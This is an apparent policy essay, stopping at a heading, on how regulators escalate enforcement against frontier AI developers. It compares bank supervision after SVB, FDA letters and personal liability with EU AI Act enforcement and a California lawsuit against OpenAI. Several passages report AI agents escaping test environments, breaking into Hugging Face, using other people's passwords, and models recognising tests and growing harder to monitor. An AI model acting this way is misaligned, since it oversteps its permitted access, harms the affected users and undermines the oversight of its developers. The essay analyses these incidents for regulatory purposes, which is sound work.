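Sixteen months passed between the liquidity findings and the failure, and supervisors spent more than seven of them working on a memorandum that would have been only an informal action.

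The findings reached the bank's leadership. *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's review, describes a meeting at which the lead supervisor told the incoming chair that the directors lacked large-bank experience and had failed to establish proper risk management. The bank had 90 days to respond to the urgent findings. It replaced its chief risk officer and hired people from larger banks, but the chief risk officer's post was vacant from April to December 2022. Supervisors could have cited the vacancy as a violation but didn't because the bank was looking for someone to fill it.

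SVB failed even though it responded to its supervisors. The May findings were about how the board oversaw risk, and a bank can respond to such findings with plans and new staff while keeping its dangerous investments. The review suggests that supervisors could have demanded temporary controls, such as limits on risk-taking or an independent review, while the bank worked on longer-term fixes. A regulator writing to an AI developer's board could easily repeat the mistake by asking only for better safety governance, which the developer could answer by forming a new committee. The regulator should also ask for a limit on the model that takes effect immediately.

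### Why the supervisors were slow

According to the review, supervisors hesitated to overturn a satisfactory rating that colleagues had issued only months before, and SVB's strong profits reassured them. Since 2018 they had also felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before acting. In 2021 they told SVB to expect a memorandum about its computer systems, then dropped it because they thought policymakers wouldn't pursue it. The later memorandum had to pass through several offices and a state agency, and waited while officials considered whether upcoming inspections would add to it.

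GAO put more of the blame on vague procedures. The Federal Reserve gave examiners ten factors to weigh, including the number of open findings, but didn't specify how many were too many. SVB had three times as many open findings as the average bank in its group. Officials replied that stricter criteria would limit their discretion when new kinds of risk appeared. That worry is fair, but SVB's examiners had plenty of discretion and didn't use it in time.

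A newer review found a different cause. Starling, a consulting firm, conducted it for the Federal Reserve, and Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, presented the initial findings in September 2026. According to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026), supervisors knew or should have known about the main weaknesses by March 2022. They held back because of a "culture of risk aversion", in which some staff thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain, and because it was unclear who had the authority to decide. Starling found that the 2018 regulatory changes had not caused the delay.

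Each review suits the official who ordered it. Michael Barr, who led the first, wanted more forceful supervision, and his staff finished it in under seven weeks. Bowman had voted for the looser bank rules of 2019. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators objected that Starling appeared to have close ties to Randal Quarles, the architect of those rules. The initial findings mainly assess three earlier government reviews (Campbell, 2026, *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*), so they add little new evidence. Still, both reviews found that supervisors saw serious problems and waited for more proof.

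Nobody knows whether a faster memorandum would have saved the bank. If SVB had signed one in September 2022, it would have had six months to carry it out, and many of its securities had already lost value by that September. An order to limit risk, issued in November 2021 before interest rates rose, would have had a much better chance of saving it.

### What has changed in bank supervision

The Federal Reserve now requires monthly reports on unresolved concerns to go directly to senior officials, which should help when findings stall in the middle of the organization. But the Fed has not finished the clearer escalation criteria that GAO asked for in March 2024. In August 2026, its staff told GAO they were still evaluating their procedures.

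Other changes have made escalation harder. In April 2026, the heads of the Federal Reserve's supervision division set new thresholds in *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026). Examiners can issue a matter requiring attention based on a threat to a bank's safety only if they find a "significant probability of significant harm" to its finances, or if significant harm has already happened. Enforcement over an unsafe practice requires an "abnormal" probability of "abnormal" harm, where "abnormal" means substantially more than significant.

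The two other federal regulators issued a similar rule in August that takes effect on 2 November 2026. Examiners can raise smaller weaknesses only as informal "observations", which a bank need not show to its board (OCC, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention*, 2026). Opponents argued that weak policies and procedures can be early signs of financial trouble. The regulators replied in the Federal Register (2026) that this didn't match their experience and that SVB's failure showed the need to focus on material financial risks.

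SVB seems a better example for the opponents. When examiners criticized its board in May 2022, they still considered its finances satisfactory. Under the new thresholds, they would have had to show that poor oversight was likely enough to cause significant financial harm, and even without them they were waiting too long for proof. An AI regulator that copied these thresholds would have trouble acting on a warning like the one inside OpenAI in May, before anyone outside the company was harmed.

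Some of the new guidance is worth copying, though. Examiners must describe each deficiency so plainly that a typical bank employee can tell what is wrong and what a fixed version would look like. If a bank finds a problem itself and promptly starts a reasonable fix, examiners will normally treat the problem as an observation. A similar rule could encourage AI developers to report defects early.

### Letters from the drug regulator

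The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a shorter sequence and makes more of it public. At the end of an inspection, its inspectors list their findings on a Form 483 and give it to the plant's management. The company has 15 business days to respond if it wants the FDA to consider its answer before deciding on its next step. If the answer is inadequate and the violations are serious, the FDA sends a warning letter, usually to the chief executive, and publishes it. The company then has another 15 business days to reply. A warning letter is not a penalty, but the FDA can hold up approval of new drugs from the plant until the company fixes the problem.

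If the company still falls short, the government can go to court, often for a consent decree. This is a settlement that a judge can enforce, unlike a bank's memorandum of understanding. It may require the company to stop production or pay outside experts to certify its repairs.

This sequence can be slow too. The FDA inspected a Boston plant owned by the biotechnology company Genzyme in autumn 2008 and sent a warning letter in February 2009. In June a virus contaminated the plant and Genzyme had to shut it, leaving patients with rare diseases short of medicine. The consent decree, under which Genzyme paid $175 million, came in May 2010, 15 months after the letter.

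Published letters put pressure on a company because investors and customers read them. Bank supervisors keep their findings confidential, so SVB's depositors did not know that the bank had 31 open findings. Publishing an AI finding too early could show attackers how to exploit the flaw and would probably make engineers more guarded. A sensible compromise might be to keep the technical finding private and publish a summary of the executive letter if its deadline passes.

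### Personal liability

A letter to a chief executive matters more if ignoring it could lead to a criminal conviction. US food and drug law allows such convictions under the Park doctrine. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, when the FDA wrote to him in 1970 about rats in a Philadelphia warehouse. The FDA then found rats in a Baltimore warehouse, wrote again, and still found signs of them when it returned in 1972. Park argued that he had delegated sanitation to people he trusted. A jury convicted him, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 1975.

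Under the doctrine, prosecutors have to prove that an executive had the authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it and didn't, but not that the executive intended the violation or even knew about it. Executives can defend themselves by showing that they were powerless to prevent or correct it. Park's fine was only $250, but the law also allows prison. Two egg company executives received three-month sentences after a 2010 salmonella outbreak.

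The Park doctrine doesn't cover AI. Prosecutors seldom use it, so its effect on executives in general is hard to measure. The first letter to Park had shown that he couldn't rely on his subordinates to deal with rats, and prosecutors used that letter against him at trial. A letter to an AI executive creates the same kind of record, which could also be useful in a civil case.

The UK's Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016, takes a less drastic approach. Parliament created it after a financial crisis in which many senior bankers said they hadn't known what was going wrong. Each top manager needs the regulator's approval and has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can fine a manager who didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it.

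In 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system and locked many of them out of their accounts. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisory arm, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had accepted a supplier's assurance that it was ready for the move without checking that assurance thoroughly enough. An AI executive would be making a similar mistake by telling a regulator that a model is fixed on the word of the team that fixed it.

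The evidence that personal liability changes conduct is encouraging but thin. In the Prudential Regulation Authority's 2020 evaluation of the regime, about 95% of the firms surveyed said it had a positive effect on individual behaviour, but firms have an incentive to tell their regulator that its rules work.

Historical evidence is more convincing. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studied bankers in New England between 1867 and 1880. Bank managers could lose their own wealth if their bank failed, but new marital property laws protected part of the household wealth of those who married after the laws passed. Banks run by these managers borrowed more, made riskier loans and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. So bankers seem to have been more careful when their own money was at stake. The chief executive of a frontier developer, who may be a billionaire, would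 hardly notice a fine the size of Abarca's, but might worry about losing the right to hold the job.

Liability also needs someone to enforce it. US law allows fines of up to $25,000 a day, before inflation adjustment, for individuals who recklessly engage in some unsafe banking practices. Yet in March 2026, three years after SVB failed, senators complained in another Senate Banking Committee letter that the Federal Reserve had still not held the bank's executives accountable.

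Liability may also discourage executives from learning about problems, because they fear punishment. An attestation should therefore cover facts the signer can check, such as which permission the company removed and how the model performed on a named test. Few honest people would sign a statement that a model is safe, and a signature from anyone who did would provide little assurance.

### Supervisors for AI developers

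Most AI regulators today see only what a developer chooses to report or what they know to ask for. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, the legal scholar Peter Wills argues that regulators should work more like bank supervisors. Under his proposal, the law would forbid a developer from training the most powerful models unless it accepts supervision. Supervisors could then read internal documents, interview staff and observe meetings. They would begin with informal guidance and, if necessary, delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

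*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills's longer paper behind the proposal, recommends supervision only where no other approach can work and the goal is important enough to justify giving officials so much discretion. Frontier AI arguably meets both conditions. An outside regulator could hardly have known about OpenAI's unreleased research model, but a supervisor who read the company's incident logs every week might have noticed the problem in May.

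Supervisors need to know a company well to notice problems, so regulators assign dedicated teams to the largest banks. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff for each of the eight largest. Doing the same for AI would be affordable because only a handful of companies train frontier models, but it would take far more staff than regulators have now. Five developers with 15 supervisors each would need 75 people. The EU AI Office has 72 working on compliance and AI safety combined, and they have other duties. Staff alone are also not enough. Silicon Valley Bank had a team of 15 supervisors by the end of 2022 and failed the following March.

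Several American proposals would get the money and expertise from the industry. They copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that US brokers must join and fund. FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), Thomas proposed the idea in April 2026, Google adopted it in June, and in July Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he wanted such a body running by the end of the year. By late July the White House was reviewing a version that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

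Thomas points out that these proposals are weakest on enforcement. They don't specify who would check compliance or what would happen if a developer disputed a finding. In Thomas's own design, the watchdog's staff would audit developers throughout the life of each model, including models that only the developer's employees use. A disputed finding would go first to a settlement process aimed at fixing the problem. If that failed, the watchdog would issue a formal decision, which the developer could appeal to the watchdog's board, then to the government supervisor and finally to a court. The watchdog could order extra testing or stricter monitoring, while the government would handle suspensions and large fines.

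Thomas also suggests that safety officers who sign off on tests might need a licence from the watchdog. This would be a good basis for personal attestation, because a licensed officer would have a professional reason to refuse to make a false statement and could take the credential to another employer if the company objected. But the full scheme needs an act of Congress, and a dispute that goes through every appeal could outlast the model, so the government would still need a way to impose temporary limits.

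### Supervisors who get too close

Officials who spend every week with the same company may come to see things its way. GAO defines regulatory capture as a regulator serving private interests at the expense of the public. AI supervisors would be especially prone to it because companies can pay so much more than regulators can. Thomas puts the pay of a high-quality AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, and a supervisor who hopes to earn that may be reluctant to antagonize a potential employer.

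Bank regulators have some defences. The OCC and the Federal Reserve move senior examiners to other banks after a few years, although the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) rejected GAO's advice to do the same for the officials who manage its large-bank cases. Other defences include a waiting period before officials can join a company they supervised, and inspections that compare several companies on the same issue. The Federal Reserve's April guidance ended most such comparisons among large banks, except where a senior official decides that the benefits outweigh the costs.

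An industry-funded watchdog would be at greater risk because the companies would help choose its leaders. Thomas would give independent members a majority on its board, as FINRA does with 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. That helps only if the independent members know enough to disagree with the others.

Senior officials can also put pressure on examiners. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, senators ask about reports that Bowman pressured or removed bank examiners after executives complained about them. These are only reports, but an AI supervisor's staff would need protection from such treatment, because frontier developers have easy access to senior politicians.

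### When the lawyers arrive

Engineers speak less freely once a company's lawyers get involved. A head nurse once pointed an inspector to incriminating files, and would probably not have done so with a lawyer in the room. Formal letters tend to bring in lawyers, so a regulator that sends them too early may lose its best source.

By the time the regulator writes to executives, the engineers have usually told it most of what it needs to know. They have reproduced the defect and explained the possible fixes. The regulator now needs a decision, which the engineers can't make. It should ask for logs and test results before it sends the formal notice, and it can keep one technical contact to discuss only how to make the fix work.

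US banks can also be more open because a federal law lets them show their supervisors legally privileged documents without giving up the privilege against anyone else. An AI developer without similar protection has to assume that whatever it shares could end up in a lawsuit. A law creating AI supervisors could fairly easily include the same rule.

### How far AI resembles banking

Banking supervisors' methods might work for AI even though AI has no agreed measure of safety. Supervisors can measure a bank's capital, the cushion that absorbs its losses, and US law requires stronger action as it shrinks. But the capital rules didn't help with SVB, whose main capital ratio was 12% at the end of 2022, higher than the average for similar banks. GAO has warned since the 1990s that capital often falls only after a bank is already in trouble.

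A regulator can also base escalation on how the company responds, which doesn't require measuring safety. Signature Bank, which failed two days after SVB, had left some of the FDIC's recommendations on liquidity unresolved since 2018, and the FDIC took enforcement action only the day before the bank failed. In August 2023 the FDIC told examiners to consider enforcement whenever a serious matter is still uncorrected at the end of an inspection cycle, and to justify in writing any decision not to escalate. An AI regulator could adopt a stricter version, in which every finding that misses its deadline moves up a level unless an official records a reason to wait. Because escalation would be the default, a nervous official could act more easily without being certain, and a captured official would find it harder to protect a company quietly.

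The comparison with banking is weaker when specifying the fix. A bank examiner can describe an adequate plan for a run on deposits because banks have written many of them. Nobody can yet describe a safe frontier model in the same detail. An AI regulator should therefore write findings about particular behaviour, such as a model using other people's passwords, and avoid general demands for better alignment, because a developer could claim to have met them and nobody could check.

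## Formal enforcement under the EU AI Act

When letters to a developer's engineers, executives and board have failed, a regulator has to use its legal powers. In the EU these belong to the European Commission, which acts through its AI Office. They can usually skip steps in the enforcement process. For example, the office can demand documents without holding talks first, and the Commission can fine a company for a past breach without having ordered a fix. But the Commission can't require measures against a systemic risk until the office has evaluated the model.

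| Step | Trigger | Provider's rights | If the provider refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical compliance dialogue | None needed | May decline, because the talks are informal | No penalty, but the office may turn to its formal powers |
| Request for information (Article 91) | The office needs information to assess compliance, or its scientific panel asks for it | A written purpose and deadline; may ask for more time | Fine |
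| Model evaluation (Article 92) | The answers are insufficient, or the office is investigating a systemic risk | Written reasons and a deadline; may object to the outside experts | Fine |
| Binding commitments (Article 93) | The provider offers them during a structured dialogue | Chooses what to offer | No penalty for offering nothing, but the Commission may require measures |
| Required measures, restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | The Commission considers them necessary and appropriate; measures against a systemic risk also need an evaluation | May offer commitments first, if the office opens a structured dialogue | Fine |
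| Fine (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach | Sees the preliminary findings and the file, replies, and can go to court | The Commission can enforce payment |

### Talks and requests for information

The technical compliance dialogue comes from the AI Office's practice, not from the Act's enforcement articles. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, describes these talks as "a first tool of choice" and says the office may use its formal powers where talks are "not sufficient". It doesn't explain how the office would decide that talks are insufficient, or how long they may last.

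A "structured dialogue" is a legal stage that the office may open before it requests information, a measure or access to a model.

In the coding agent example, the office could use a request for information to demand logs showing how often the agent used other people's passwords, and the company's own test results. Lawyers may answer for the company, but under Article 91 the company remains fully responsible if their answer is incomplete or misleading.

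There has been some confusion about whether providers must answer the AI Office's requests for information. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office titled its first requests "Simple request for information". A company may ignore a simple request under another part of the Act, *Article 75a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), which the EU added in July 2026. That article lets the office request information either by simple request or by formal decision. With a simple request, the office must tell the company that it need not reply, though any reply must be correct. Agence Europe traces this exemption to a compromise among the EU's 27 governments.

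Article 75a covers AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, while Article 91 covers the models they run on. A provider must answer any request made under Article 91, whatever the request is called, because the article says the provider "shall supply the information requested". The distinction could still cause disputes with OpenAI, which makes both the model and the chatbot. OpenAI could decline to answer a simple request about ChatGPT from the AI Office under Article 75a. Every request has to state its legal basis, so the company can check which rule applies.

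Sources also give different maximum fines for a provider that withholds information or denies access to its model. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, put the maximum at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. The European Commission's *Article 101*, which reproduces the text in force since 27 July 2026, sets it at 3% or €15 million for all the offences listed, including ignoring a request, giving a misleading answer and denying access. The lower figure may come from Article 99(5), which, according to Mondaq, applies to misleading information about AI systems.

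If the maximum fine were 1% for refusing to answer and 3% for the underlying breach, a company with something to hide would do better to refuse. When the maximums are equal, it gains much less by hiding the evidence.

### Evaluating the model

*Article 92* of the Act lets the AI Office test a model itself, or have independent experts test it, if the company's documents weren't enough to show whether the company complies or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The most obvious reason to investigate a systemic risk is a formal alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts, but the office doesn't have to wait for one.

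Article 92 mentions access to source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, lets the AI Office demand much more, including the model's weights, access to the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change its internal state while it runs. The office can ask for everything the company's own employees can see. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do.

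This access would help with models that recognise tests. Evaluators could look for signs of this recognition inside the model and check whether it behaves worse when they suppress those signs. Without logs, the company also couldn't easily train its next model to pass the same tests. Few outside testers have had anything close to this access.

The Commission may have more trouble finding suitable experts. Before appointing one, it has to consider any contracts between the expert and the provider over at least the previous 12 months, and the provider can object in writing to the appointment. Apollo Research signed an agreement with OpenAI in November, so OpenAI's critics could reasonably question its independence, although the contract wouldn't automatically disqualify it. Christoph notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, and many of them presumably got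 their experience by working with the developers.

### Commitments and orders

Under Article 93, the conditions for the European Commission to order a fix depend on the type of fix. The Commission can require a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU. It can require measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation supports them. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, with no stated condition beyond "necessary and appropriate".

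Read literally, this wording makes it easier to ban a model than to order a safeguard for it. A court would probably not accept a ban on weaker evidence than a safeguard requires, because measures under EU law should be proportionate. But the wording still leaves a gap for defects that are serious but not systemic. If the coding agent steals passwords from a few hundred customers, that may not count as a systemic risk across the EU, and the Commission would have no clear power to order a modest fix.

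The coding agent's maker could avoid an order by making a binding commitment, perhaps to block the agent's access to stored passwords within a week and let an outside laboratory check the block. The Commission would then declare that it had no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, in which companies can settle an investigation without a finding that they broke the rules. A commitment is probably the best outcome for both sides when the company is willing to make the fix but wants to avoid a public verdict.

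Article 101 doesn't list breaking a binding commitment as a separate offence. Under the July regulation, the Commission can reopen a closed case if the company breaks its commitments or supplied misleading information, if measures prove ineffective, or if the model's systemic risk changes significantly. It might then have to prove the original breach before it could fine the company. A cautious Commission would gather that proof before accepting the commitment, while the evidence is still fresh.

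The July regulation also lets the Commission order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if it has found an apparent breach and there is a risk of serious damage. It can do this before it opens proceedings. Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 of the Act do not mention this power, so a company could argue in court that the Commission gave itself more authority than the Act gives it.

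The office has limited powers to inspect premises and question staff. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission reserves the right to interview AI companies' staff during investigations. Article 75a gives it powers to enter offices, copy records and question employees, but only for AI systems and only on premises in the EU. The Act's main rules for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, according to WSGR Data Advisor. For now, an inspection would be of limited use against an unsafe model built in San Francisco.

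### What a fine would cost

Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The provider then gets access to the file, though only its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the unredacted documents. It can challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

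A company gains little by waiting for the time limit on fines to run out. The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine, and every request for information or invitation to a structured dialogue restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. The larger weakness is that the fine doesn't clearly grow while a company refuses to comply. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments in passing, which usually rise with each day of refusal, but sets no rate for them.

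How well a fine deters delay depends on the company's turnover. Christoph estimated that 3% of the turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion, which implies turnover of more than €300 billion. Taking €300 billion exactly, the maximum fine is

0.03 × €300 billion = €9 billion

Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI product earns Google €100 million a week in the EU, and that Google would have to take it off the market there for eight weeks to fix it. Permanently refusing the fix would save €800 million. The fine would arrive perhaps two years later, so at Scholz's discount factor of 0.8 a year, the maximum fine of €9 billion would be equivalent to €5.76 billion today. Google would expect to gain from refusing only if it estimated the chance of that fine at below about 14%.

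The Commission rarely imposes the maximum fine, though. In July it announced an €890 million fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large online platforms, as Soares reported. That law allows fines of up to 10% of turnover, or €30 billion on the same assumption, so Google's fine was about 3% of the maximum. The same share of the AI Act's maximum would be about €270 million, worth about €170 million today. Google would then gain by refusing even if it were certain to be fined. If the fine were certain, it would have to be at least €1.25 billion, or about 0.4% of turnover, to remove that gain.

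A company that earns most of its money from AI could be harder to deter. If its turnover were €30 billion and it had the same €800 million to gain, even the maximum fine of €900 million would count as only €576 million. The Commission would have to restrict the product instead, which would cost the company €100 million a week from the start, so refusing the fix would no longer save it money.

### What the AI Office has done since August

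The AI Office sent its first formal requests about three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler and Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, both date them to 24 August. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late for the first requests, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had received requests.

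Some of the office's requests concerned safety, and covered security, outside testing and how companies monitor their models after release. According to Mondaq, the others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal talks. A formal demand makes sense for these companies, since they had already turned down those talks.

The duty to publish training-data summaries is a good test of persuasion because it is clear and fairly easy to meet. It has applied since August 2025, although models already on the market then have until August 2027. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, looked for summaries last winter and found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Of the five summaries they graded from other developers, four passed, including those from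 Hugging Face and the academic project Swiss AI, so small teams could clearly produce them. A few months of friendly supervision had not persuaded some of the richest companies to publish summaries.

The office took longer to ask about the summer's break-ins. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that the office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Bloomberg's sources date the questions about the break-ins to October. But according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the office had sent specific questions about the break-ins on Friday 6 November, after both companies had answered a more general request. Her dates are more likely to be right, since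 Bloomberg relied on anonymous sources and may have combined the two requests.

The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had affected Europe. Uuk (2026) adds in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen added that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

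OpenAI and Anthropic both replied to the Commission's requests for information by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against them that month, or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. As of 5 December the proceedings had not opened, and Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* still described them as planned. Some headlines had been calling the requests an investigation since October, which makes enforcement look further along than it is.

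The Commission can demand documents, evaluate models and require measures without opening proceedings. Proceedings are the formal route to a fine, so opening them would mainly show the companies that the Commission was considering one. An evaluation would be more useful for finding out whether the companies have fixed their test environments, but the spokesperson's statement suggests that the Commission had not yet asked either company for access to a model.

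### Whether the Act covers models in testing

OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the Act doesn't apply to the break-ins because they happened during tests. Article 2, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces it, covers companies "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union". OpenAI never sold the research model that did most of the hacking at Hugging Face, and the Act has exemptions for research. Punto Informatico reports that some legal experts conclude the Act covers only models already on the market.

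A Commission official disagreed, saying that the rules don't apply during testing but begin to apply if the model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. This reading strains the text, because placing a product on the market normally means offering it to customers, and OpenAI offered this model to nobody. It is also hard to see how the company could have broken a duty to prevent the escape if the rules began to apply only when the model escaped.

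The risk-assessment argument made by Bloomberg's sources is stronger. KultureGeek cites Article 55, which requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce risks from developing them. OpenAI is clearly such a provider, because it sells other advanced models in the EU. On this view, the way OpenAI runs its tests is the breach, whether or not the escaped model was ever for sale.

OpenAI could reply that Article 55 applies separately to each model on the market and that the research model was not one of them. A court might then ask how closely the research was connected to OpenAI's products. The Commission has a strong case if OpenAI tests future products in the same environment, because poor containment is then part of how it develops them. The case is weaker if the research model was a separate experiment. It is also stronger for any model that was already on the market when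 it broke out of a test.

The companies could also object to the timing. All the incidents they disclosed in July happened before the Commission gained its powers on 2 August 2026. The duties had applied since August 2025, so the companies can't claim there was no rule to break, but they could argue that the Commission may not fine them for conduct before it had those powers. The escape at OpenAI on 20 September happened afterward, so it may be the safer basis for a case, although it did far less damage than the break-in at Hugging Face.

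Only the Court of Justice can settle these questions, and doing so will probably take years. In the meantime, the AI Office can reduce the risk of losing in court by asking about models on the market. For example, it could demand that OpenAI explain how it contained each of its current products during testing. The answer would reveal much of what the office needs to know about the test environment, and OpenAI would have little basis for refusing to answer.

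### Whether the talks are too soft

Critics think the AI Office is too patient. Before the Office's powers took effect, researchers and campaigners urged the Commission to use them "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the appeal, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. In November several groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, asked EU leaders to follow up the information requests with the full range of powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. Uuk reports that they also want the EU to check companies' claims independently, because the most demanding duties depend largely on what the companies declare.

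The office has good reasons to start with talks. The law is new, and nobody yet knows exactly what an adequate risk assessment for a frontier model looks like. The Commission says the talks help clarify such questions. Companies may also volunteer more information in informal talks, and OpenAI and Anthropic both briefed the Commission before going public.

But friendly talks had not worked equally well with every company. In May, when the Commission was seeking access to new models with advanced hacking skills, The Decoder reported that talks with OpenAI were under way but cooperation with Anthropic was proving more difficult. Virkkunen's admission about the press is also awkward for the office, because early information is supposed to be the main benefit of good relations with companies.

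The criticism is only partly fair. The office had no formal powers in its first year, so it could do little except talk, and it sent its first requests soon after gaining them. Its pace also resembles the Commission's under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Christoph recalls that the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X within months of those rules taking effect, and that no early case led to a fine in the first year. Proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January would come four to six months after the AI Act's powers began, still within Touzet's window.

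The office was slower on the issue that mattered most. If Virkkunen's date is right, 108 days passed between OpenAI's admission in July and the office's specific questions about the incidents. During that time, another OpenAI model got out of its test environment. The general request in August covered security, but a company could answer it without explaining why its agents kept getting onto the internet. The office could have asked for that explanation in August with very little effort, while continuing to talk to the companies.

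The lack of a deadline for the AI Office's talks with developers is a bigger problem than the fact that it talks first. Articles 91 to 93 don't require the office to move on from talks by a certain date. It could set its own deadline, perhaps 30 days for a serious incident, after which it would send a formal request by default.

Understaffing may explain some of the delay. The office's compliance team had to handle more than 30 companies over training data alone. A full evaluation, with access to a model's weights and internal state, could easily occupy much of the safety team for weeks. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, more than twice the 72 now in the two teams. For now, Touzet's advice to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models seems right, even if some smaller companies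 then publish their training-data summaries late.

### Pressure from Washington

Both companies facing the first proceedings are American, and President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target US firms. After the Google fine in July, he said the EU was "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Bloomberg expects formal AI probes to add to the tension.

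Nobody has shown that this pressure has slowed the AI Office, and the Commission announced the Google fine despite months of American criticism. The Commission also has a fairly good answer to the charge of discrimination. Borak reported that the August requests went to companies in Europe and Asia as well as the United States. Virkkunen has pointed out that several US states are also investigating, and California has since gone further than the Commission by suing OpenAI.

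The politics may also be getting easier. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, EU officials hoped the Democrats' victory in the November midterms would make a global agreement on AI more likely. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, saw a chance to discuss the subject with Congress but expected it to take time. Trump remains president until January 2029, so developers would release several more generations of models if the Commission waited for a friendlier White House.

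This kind of pressure probably matters least for information requests, which place little burden on a company and attract little attention in Washington. It matters much more for an order to withdraw an American model, which would also anger the European businesses that depend on it. The Commission could prepare narrower orders that it could defend to both Washington and European businesses, such as suspending one dangerous feature in the EU.

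## Enforcement by state attorneys general in the United States

A US state attorney general, unlike the European Commission, has to go to court to make a developer change a model. In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in.

### From questions to a lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, seems to have begun with informal questions. In early September he said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Asking was unusually easy for him because OpenAI had agreed in 2025 to make its senior staff available to him every quarter.

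Bonta announced a formal investigation in the first days of September 2026. The announcement is easy to misdate to August because the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) dates it to "last month". The release is from 1 October, but its web page carries a timestamp from late the previous evening, which would make "last month" August. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a separate investigation in August.

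On 30 September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a formal demand for information that he can issue without suing first. The day before, the heads of several AI companies and OpenAI's Greg Brockman had signed voluntary safety standards at the White House (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). OpenAI said it looked forward to giving Bonta the information.

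Bonta sued in San Francisco Superior Court 47 days later, on 16 November, which was 118 days after OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own. California was much faster than the European Commission, which took 108 days just to send its specific questions about the break-ins.

California may have skipped a step by suing OpenAI. State law lets the attorney general ask a judge to enforce a subpoena when a company's answers are inadequate, which would have been a smaller escalation than a lawsuit. But enforcing a subpoena could only have made OpenAI hand over information, and Attorney General Rob Bonta also wanted changes to how the company tests its models.

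### Whether OpenAI resisted

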